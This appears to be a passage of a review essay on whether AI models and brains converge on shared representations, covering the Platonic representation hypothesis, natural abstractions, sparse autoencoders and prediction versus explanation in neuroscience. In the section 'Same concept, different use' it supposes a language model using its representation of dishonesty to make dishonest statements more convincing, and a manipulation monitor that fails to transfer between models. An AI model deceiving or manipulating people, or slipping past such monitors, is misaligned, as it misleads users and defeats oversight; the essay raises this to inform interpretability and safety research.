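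Missing information in the captions explains only part of the difference. Koepke and colleagues used a language model to write longer descriptions of ImageNet photographs, but agreement between vision and language stopped improving at 100–250 words. Even with 500 words, it reached only 51–58% of the agreement between vision models under RSA, compared with 83–92% under CKA. CKA gives more weight to the directions in which activity varies most. Using only three of these directions gave the highest RSA score, 0.75, and adding the rest lowered it to 0.55.

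In EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026), Maria Brbić says the 2024 paper's team had a "very constructive" reaction to her group's findings. Koepke and colleagues thank Phillip Isola, the paper's senior author, for discussing their disagreements openly. Before either critique appeared, Isola argued in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) that finding what models have in common explains more than listing their differences. Alexei Efros, a co-author of *Back into Plato's Cave*, thinks the differences are more revealing.

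### Shared relations or a shared reality

Even complete agreement between models would not show that they had found the true structure of the world. *Reality and Practice* accepts the evidence of convergence but points out that the mathematics concerns only relations of similarity between items. In the simplified world, these similarities depend on how often things occur together in the data. The idea of an underlying Platonic reality goes beyond this mathematics. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) makes a related objection, that a statistical model of reality is not a representation, so representations cannot converge on it.

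*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises an old problem from the philosophy of mind. If an animal enters the same brain state when it sees a dog and when it sees a fox in poor light, the state might represent "dog" and sometimes be wrong, or "dog or dimly lit fox" and always be right. Agreement between two models does not settle which interpretation is correct, because both models may respond to the same foxes.

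Models may also converge because of their training data. Most large models learn from what people have chosen to photograph, write about and put on the internet. The essay *an ontology of representations limits of universality* argues that models are converging on the human-scale world as human instruments and theories present it. Huh and colleagues acknowledge a similar possibility, that researchers favour systems that behave like people. Either explanation would weaken the claim that convergence reflects reality, but would give models and human brains another reason to be similar.

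The original claim may also be more modest than its name suggests. According to the blog post *some thoughts on the platonic representation*, one of the authors said the theory merely reminded them of Plato's cave and that they did not mean to advocate "wholesale, unelaborated Platonism".

### What networks share with brains

Huh and colleagues extend their hypothesis to brains because brains and networks face the same problem of finding structure in images, sounds and text. They rely on earlier brain studies for this. Later researchers have tested the extension to brains by checking whether the features that many networks share are also the ones that match the brain.

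Chen and Bonner found that vision networks and the human brain share some of the same dimensions. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of its most widely shared dimensions had little effect on its similarity to human fMRI responses. This supports the idea of a common core, but it also shows that a network can get a good similarity score with very few dimensions, even though visual cortex presumably distinguishes images in many more than ten ways. Koepke and colleagues likewise found that the vision and language models they compared agreed best on a few broad directions.

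In *Universality of representation in biological and artificial neural networks* (2024), Eghbal Hosseini, Evelina Fedorenko and others selected sentences and images that many models represent similarly, and others that they represent differently. The models matched brain responses better for the stimuli they represented similarly. If each model resembled the brain because of features specific to that model, agreement between models would not predict how well they match the brain. However, the stimuli on which models agree may simply be easier to tell apart, for both models and brains.

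*Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* found that the shared dimensions also predict people's judgements of which objects are similar, and that people can often say what these dimensions mean.

In 2025, Ángela López-Cardona and others reviewed 25 fMRI studies of language models and concluded that the results support the Platonic hypothesis. But most such studies predict brain activity from the model and not the reverse, so they would miss features that only the model has. Brain scores also level off as models grow, which gives little reason to expect larger models to eventually match the brain completely.

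Two systems can share dimensions but weight them differently. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2025), Florian Mahner, Martin Hebart and others collected people's odd-one-out choices among three objects and derived similar choices from a vision network's activations. They worked out which dimensions best explained each set of choices. People relied mainly on meaning, such as whether something is an animal or a tool, while the network relied more on visual properties such as colour, texture and shape. Regression can hide this difference by reweighting the dimensions.

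A model's training also affects how closely it resembles the brain. In 2025, Joséphine Raugel, Jean-Rémi King and others compared versions of the vision model DINOv3 that differed in size, amount of training and type of image. All three factors affected similarity to the brain, and the largest models trained on the most human-centred images matched it best. This suggests that models come to resemble human brains partly by learning from images similar to what people see.

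### Natural abstractions

*Interpretability* research tries to explain what happens inside a network in terms that people can understand. Convergence would make this much easier, because a feature found in one model should then exist in other models too and correspond to a concept that people already have.

In 2021, John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, set out a theory of why models and brains might converge on the same representations. Under his *natural abstraction hypothesis*, most physical systems have short summaries that contain everything relevant to distant parts of the world, many kinds of mind learn roughly the same summaries, and these summaries are the concepts people use. A gas, for example, contains a vast number of molecules, but its temperature, pressure and volume are enough to predict most of its effects on things at a distance.

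Wentworth and David Lorell later expressed this idea mathematically. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are two parts of a system. A summary Λ is a *natural latent* if X₁ and X₂ are independent once Λ is known, and if either part alone is enough to work out Λ. For example, if X₁ and X₂ are two long series of tosses of the same coin, the coin's bias is approximately a natural latent. Either series is enough to estimate the bias, and once the bias is known, seeing one series doesn't help predict the other.

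Suppose another mind uses a different summary, M, that also makes X₁ and X₂ independent. Either X₁ or X₂ alone is enough to work out Λ. If M left Λ uncertain, then learning X₁ would reveal Λ and therefore something new about X₂. This is impossible because X₁ and X₂ are independent given M, so M must determine Λ. If M is also a natural latent, then Λ determines M by the same argument, and the two summaries contain the same information.

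The proof assumes that both minds assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂. It applies only to things that have a natural latent, and many human concepts may not have one. It also doesn't establish how a network stores the information. Two networks could both contain Λ in forms that no weighted sum can extract, and researchers might then fail to find it in either.

### Moving features between models

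Researchers have looked for shared features with *sparse autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's activations h as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

h ≈ Σᵢ aᵢdᵢ

Each dᵢ is a direction in the model's activity, called a feature, and most of the strengths aᵢ are zero for any given input. Researchers read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and try to name what the texts have in common, such as dogs or legal language.

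In 2024, Michael Lan, Fazl Barez and others used sparse autoencoders to compare language models. They ran the same text through two models, paired the features that were active on the same words, and measured whether the features in one model were related to each other in a similar way to their partners in the other. The similarity was significantly higher than for random pairs, especially in the middle layers. But choosing the best partner for each feature favours features that match, so we can learn little from the result about how many features have no counterpart.

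A feature may also seem to have no counterpart in another model because of how the autoencoder was trained. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same activations of one Llama model, starting from different random weights. With dictionaries of about 131,000 features, only 30% of the features appeared in both autoencoders. The features an autoencoder finds are therefore not simply a list of the model's concepts, and failing to find one in a second model does not show that the second model lacks the concept.

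In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Rishi Jha, John Morris and others used text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent whole passages, rather than features. They learned to translate one model's embeddings into another's without any pairs that represent the same text. Their network maps both kinds of embedding into a common space and out again. It is trained to produce translations that are hard to distinguish from the second model's real embeddings, to recover the original when translating back, and to preserve the similarities between passages.

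For the best pairs of models, the cosine similarity between a translation and the correct embedding reached 0.92, where 1 means they point in the same direction. In the best cases, the method matched more than 8,000 shuffled embeddings without error. These results are stronger evidence of shared structure than a similarity score, because the method could not have worked if the two arrangements had little in common. However, developers train embedding models to place texts with similar meanings close together, so some of the similarity comes from that training. Koepke and colleagues note that unpaired matching of vision and language models has worked only in restricted settings, such as collections with a hundred categories.

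#### Same concept, different use

Two models can arrange concepts in the same way and still use them differently. Suppose two models have the same activations h for every input, and each uses a score to determine whether to produce a proposed statement. If the first model's score is w·h and the second's is −w·h, the second will give its highest scores to the statements that the first scores lowest, even though their representations are identical by every measure of similarity.

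The difference between representing a concept and acting on it matters most for values. To predict human writing well, a language model needs to represent which statements people call dishonest. It could use that information to avoid dishonest statements or to make them more convincing. Finding a feature that matches the human concept of honesty would therefore help researchers decide which part of the model to study, but it wouldn't show whether the model tends to be honest.

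Values may also depend on the distinctions that models share least. Persuasion and manipulation, for instance, probably have similar representations in any language model, but the difference between them is morally important. If models represent broad categories similarly but differ on details, a monitor that detects manipulation in one model could miss some cases in another. In the EPFL article, Gröger says that the remaining global differences between models matter for making AI systems follow human intentions.

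To test whether two models use the same feature in the same way, researchers would need to change it in both and compare the effects on behaviour. Similarity alone predicts these effects poorly, even within one model, as Pinier and colleagues found when they removed the attention heads most similar to human EEG.

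## Whether prediction amounts to explanation

Researchers often describe a network that predicts brain activity well as a model of how the brain works. The reasoning behind this has three steps:

- If a network computes as the brain does, its activity will predict the brain's.
- This network's activity predicts the brain's.
- Therefore this network computes as the brain does.

In *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks* (2023), Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin used formal logic to write out published arguments that a network works like the brain because it predicts brain activity. They objected that such arguments commit the fallacy of *affirming the consequent*, since the network might predict brain activity for some other reason. For example, a quartz watch accurately predicts what a pendulum clock will show, even though it keeps time by a different mechanism.

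### A matter of degree

Guest and Martin are right about the logic, but the same objection applies to every argument from a successful prediction to a theory, and science depends on such arguments. A successful prediction can't prove a theory, but it can make the theory more probable. How much more depends on how often wrong theories make the same prediction. If p is the probability that a model is right before the test, a the share of right models that pass and b the share of wrong models that pass, then after a pass the probability is

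pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Nobody knows these quantities for models of the brain, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose a network has a 20% chance of computing as a brain area does, and that 90% of right models and 60% of wrong ones would reach a certain prediction score. Out of 100 such networks, 18 would be right and reach the score, and 48 would be wrong and reach it. A network that reaches the score therefore has an 18 in 66 chance of being right, or 27%. If only 10% of wrong models could pass, the chance would be 69%:

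| Test (illustrative numbers) | Right models that pass | Wrong models that pass | Chance of being right after a pass | Chance after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prediction score | 90% | 60% | 27% | 6% |
| Stricter test | 90% | 10% | 69% | 3% |

In this example, we learn more from a low score on the ordinary test than from a high one. Passing ten ordinary tests would raise the chance to about 94% if the tests were independent, but they rarely are. If shading and curved outlines occur together in one set of photographs, they probably do in the next set too, and a model that uses the wrong one will pass both tests.

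A test is stricter when rival models make different predictions on it. Controversial stimuli are designed to produce such disagreements. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, who helped develop them, discusses the approach in the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026).

Simulations can give some idea of how often wrong models predict well, because the researchers know the right answer. Nautilus' *AI is helping scientists explain the brain* describes the work of Tatiana Engel, who studies decision-making with flexible models that learn their own equations from neural recordings. Researchers usually judge such models by how well they predict new recordings. In 2020, Mikhail Genkin and Engel reported that many models predicted the data equally well but described the underlying process incorrectly. They found it more reliable to fit models to different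 samples of the data and trust only the features that appeared each time.

The calculation also treats every model as either right or wrong. In *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience*, Rajpal (2026) reports that the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick thinks it "extremely unlikely" that AI does exactly what people do, and "pretty unlikely" that the processes have nothing in common. She expects some shared mechanisms and some completely different ones. If she is right, researchers need to find out which parts of a network correspond to the brain, and they can't learn that from a single score.

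### Abstraction and hard tasks

Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins defended networks as explanations in two companion papers, first posted in 2021. One deals with what it means for a network and a brain to share a mechanism. Any description of a mechanism leaves out some detail. No two people have matching sets of neurons in visual cortex, yet neuroscientists accept that everyone's visual cortex works in much the same way. Cao and Yamins propose a similar standard for networks: a network's parts should map onto a brain's by the kind of transformation that maps one animal's brain onto another's. A network can meet this standard without spikes or neurotransmitters, but its intermediate stages must correspond to the brain's.

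This standard is reasonable, but current networks don't fully meet it. Thobani and colleagues later tried to identify the right transformations by experiment. Höfling and colleagues found that no model layer matched a visual area's relations to other areas as closely as another person's brain did. Muzellec and Kar found many network units that recordings from IT could not predict. They warned that relying on such models could lead neuroscientists to misleading conclusions, according to WAM's *Study finds AI processes visual information differently from human brain* (2026).

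Cao and Yamins's other paper gives a reason to expect shared mechanisms. An easy task has many solutions. To tell a white square from a black one, for example, a network could measure the brightness of any pixel inside the square. Recognising thousands of kinds of object at any size, from any angle and in any light rules out most such shortcuts. If a hard task has only a few solutions, a network and a brain that both do it well are likely to have found similar ones. Cao and Yamins call this inverse relation between difficulty and the number of solutions *contravariance*.

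This argument raises the starting probability in the calculation above. If the difficulty of the task justified starting at 50% instead of 20%, reaching the ordinary score would raise the chance to 60%.

The evidence for the argument is mixed. In a study by Pagan and colleagues, rats used different mixtures of mechanisms for the same task, even though they had the same kind of brain. In vision, more accurate networks no longer predict the brain much better, although the argument would lead us to expect them to. A defender can reply that the rats' task was too easy, and that the visual system did not evolve to label photographs. Both replies are plausible, but if researchers decide that a task was unsuitable only after finding a mismatch, no result could count against the argument.

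A brain also has to work with little energy, slow neurons and limited experience. These constraints may rule out solutions available to a network, so the two could solve the same task differently, however hard it is. The argument is therefore most convincing when a network also faces some of the brain's other constraints, as Sussillo and colleagues' regularised network did. It resembled motor cortex more closely than an unregularised network.

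### Explaining why a brain has a property

Networks may also help explain the brain without sharing its mechanism. *Using Artificial Neural Networks to Ask 'Why' Questions of Minds and Brains* (Nancy Kanwisher, Meenakshi Khosla and Katharina Dobs, 2023) recommends using networks to find out why brains have the properties they do. If a property appears in networks trained on one task but not in networks trained on others, brains may have that property because they do that task well.

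Dobs, Kanwisher and others used this approach to study why people have unusual difficulty recognising upside-down faces, which some psychologists had taken as a sign that the brain processes faces in a special way. Networks trained to identify faces had the same difficulty, but networks trained to recognise objects did not, even when they had seen as many faces and had also learned to detect them. A network trained to distinguish car models did worse with upside-down cars, and networks trained on upside-down faces did worse with upright ones.

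The difficulty therefore seems to come from learning to tell similar things apart in their usual orientation. This is more of an explanation than a high prediction score would be, because the researchers varied the training and the effect changed as expected. The result doesn't show how the brain identifies a face, or that people's difficulty must have the same cause.

Adrien Doerig, Tim Kietzmann and others think it is a mistake to judge the whole approach by the successes and failures of today's networks. In *The Neuroconnectionist Research Programme* (2023), they follow the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who argued that a research programme has core assumptions that no single experiment can refute, and that scientists should judge it by whether it keeps producing new insights. Doerig and colleagues treat networks as a language for stating and testing specific theories of the brain, and conclude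 that the programme is making good progress.

Some results support them. For example, Kell and colleagues used a network to form a new hypothesis about how areas of auditory cortex differ, and recordings confirmed it. But Lakatos's standard also requires that researchers not defend a programme just by explaining away its failures. If they blame every failure on the particular network, they need to show that its replacement also predicts something new.

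### Controlled experiments

Jeffrey Bowers and others argued in detail against relying on prediction in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2023). Most comparisons rank models by how well they predict responses to photographs. Many features occur together in photographs, so a high score doesn't show which ones produced it.

Psychologists have long avoided this problem with controlled experiments, in which they change one property of an image and keep the others the same. Bowers and colleagues reviewed such experiments on topics including Gestalt grouping, visual illusions and the relations between an object's parts. They concluded that networks account for almost none of the results and urged researchers to build models that account for them.

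*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article together with replies from other researchers:

- James DiCarlo, Yamins and others argued that a scientific understanding of vision requires models that can process any image, and a common system for evaluating them.
- Bradley Love and Robert Mok objected that the proposal would replace networks that can recognise objects with toy models tested against a checklist of laboratory findings. The most basic test, they wrote, is whether a model can do its task.
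- Tal Golan, Kriegeskorte and others argued, much as Doerig and colleagues had, that networks are a language for stating hypotheses and not a single hypothesis.
- Katherine Hermann, Aran Nayebi and others wanted researchers to train networks on more human-like tasks before judging them.
- Drew Linsley and Thomas Serre agreed that networks often use different strategies from people, and showed that the problem was getting worse as networks became larger and more accurate. They thought that better training data and learning methods could fix it.

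In their response, Bowers and colleagues accepted that networks will be important for modelling vision, but disagreed with many of the replies about how to judge a network's similarity to people.

Researchers can meet both sides' main demands by running controlled experiments on networks that process any image. Kar's laboratory did this with the illusion that shifts an object's apparent position, and the networks it tested failed to reproduce the shift seen in people and macaque IT. Results like this support Bowers and colleagues' view that prediction scores hide important differences. But they don't favour the simpler models that Love and Mok criticised, because a model that explains an illusion but can't recognise objects leaves out most of vision.

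### Prediction, mechanism and understanding

The debate now also covers *foundation models*, which are large networks trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, argue that accurate prediction by such models does not guarantee understanding. They want researchers to connect what the models compute to the mechanisms behind brain activity and thought.

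Planetary motion is a useful test case because the law behind it is already known. In 2025, Keyon Vafa and others trained a transformer that accurately predicted the paths of planets in simulated solar systems. When they trained it further to output the gravitational forces on the planets, its answers did not follow Newton's law, and the formulas that best described them differed from one sample of solar systems to another. A network could likewise predict brain activity accurately without containing anything like the brain's rules.

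Some neuroscientists hope to predict first and understand later, an approach that *Asking the right questions* calls "predict, then simplify". The paper notes that DiCarlo has presented neuroscience as an engineering problem in which the main goal is to make models as accurate as possible. Researchers then try to explain why the best model works.

The second step may not be possible. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding* points out that good theories are short. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, for example, describes a neuron's spike with four variables, few enough for people to simulate in their heads. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* asks whether a comparably short description exists for models with so many parameters.

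Whether the difference between prediction and explanation matters depends on the purpose. Bashivan and colleagues designed images that excited V4 neurons without having a short theory of V4, and accurate predictions might also be enough to find a useful drug or pattern of brain stimulation. Knowing the mechanism is more important when conditions change, because it helps researchers judge whether the predictions will still hold.

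### Networks as model organisms

A *model organism* is a species, such as the fruit fly or the mouse, that biologists study partly to learn about other species. In The Transmitter's *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (2026), Mariya Toneva proposes treating pretrained networks in the same way. Researchers build a traditional computational model to test a mechanism they have chosen, but nobody chose the mechanisms inside a pretrained network. Researchers must therefore first find out how the network works, as they would with a mouse. They can then change parts of it and observe the effects.

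Toneva illustrates this with text models that predict activity in auditory cortex, even though they have never received sound. Words with more letters usually have more speech sounds, so a model that represents the length of written words can predict responses to spoken ones. When her group located and disrupted this information in a model, the model could no longer predict activity in auditory cortex. They noticed the problem only because neuroscientists understand auditory cortex fairly well. A similar coincidence could easily mislead researchers studying brain areas that are less well understood.

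If a network doesn't resemble the brain enough to be useful, Toneva suggests brain-tuning it, as her group did with speech models, and then studying what it has learned in order to form new hypotheses about the brain. She acknowledges that this takes a lot of data and that researchers are still working out how to map networks onto brains.

Her proposal makes a weaker claim about networks than the inference that Guest and Martin criticised, because a model organism is only a source of hypotheses. Changing a network can show which of its features produce a high score. To learn whether the brain uses the same features, researchers still have to test the brain, for example with stimuli in which word length and number of sounds vary independently.

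Conwell, Prince and colleagues called networks model organisms in their 2024 comparison of vision models. Marc Coutanche, a psychologist at Rice University, objects to the term in *Reserve the term 'model organism' for biological systems* (The Transmitter, 2026). He argues that applying it to networks could distort funding priorities and disregards the explanatory power of organisms' shared evolutionary history.

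The objection about evolution matters more for this debate. Mice and people inherited much of their brain structure from a common ancestor, so biologists have a reason to expect a mechanism found in mice to exist in people. A network has no such ancestry, although hard tasks might give a weaker reason to expect similarity. The choice of words is less important, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) notes that biologists and philosophers disagree even about which species count as model organisms.

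### Models of the brain without a body

In November 2026, *The Journal of Neuroscience* published a debate between Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault about models trained on large amounts of brain data. According to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026), they discuss whether a model that predicts brain activity will also help explain how the brain works, and whether such an explanation requires modelling the body. Several teams are spending tens of millions of dollars on the approach. Meta, Stanford University and Neuralink are among those that released such models or began building them in 2026.

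These models were trained to predict brain activity, so a high prediction score is even weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it is for a network trained only on a task. Predicting something outside the training is more informative. The model of mouse brain activity in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* also predicted neurons' anatomical types and connections, which it was not trained to do. It must have captured something about the circuit, although that is far from explaining how the circuit works.

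The argument for including the body starts from the fact that a brain receives information only through the sense organs and acts only through muscles and other parts of the body. The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar* adds that an animal's movements determine what it senses next. When a monkey moves its eyes, for example, it changes the input to its visual cortex. In most vision experiments, the researcher chooses every image, so the recordings capture little of the effect of movement on sensory input.

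A model fitted to recordings can learn some of the body's effects without representing the body, because those effects are already in the data. But it may fail if the body changes. If a monkey reaches with a weight on its arm, the same muscle commands produce a different movement. A model that includes the arm could calculate the difference, but a model fitted only to reaches without the weight has no way to do so.

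How much of the body a model needs depends on what researchers want to explain. A model of the first 100 milliseconds of IT's response to a flashed picture can probably leave out the muscles, but a model of motor cortex probably can't. Sussillo and colleagues' networks already included part of the body, because they had to produce recorded muscle activity. Mineault's own 2024 proposals for AI safety included simulating brains together with bodies, but such models can be useful without being necessary for every explanation of the brain.
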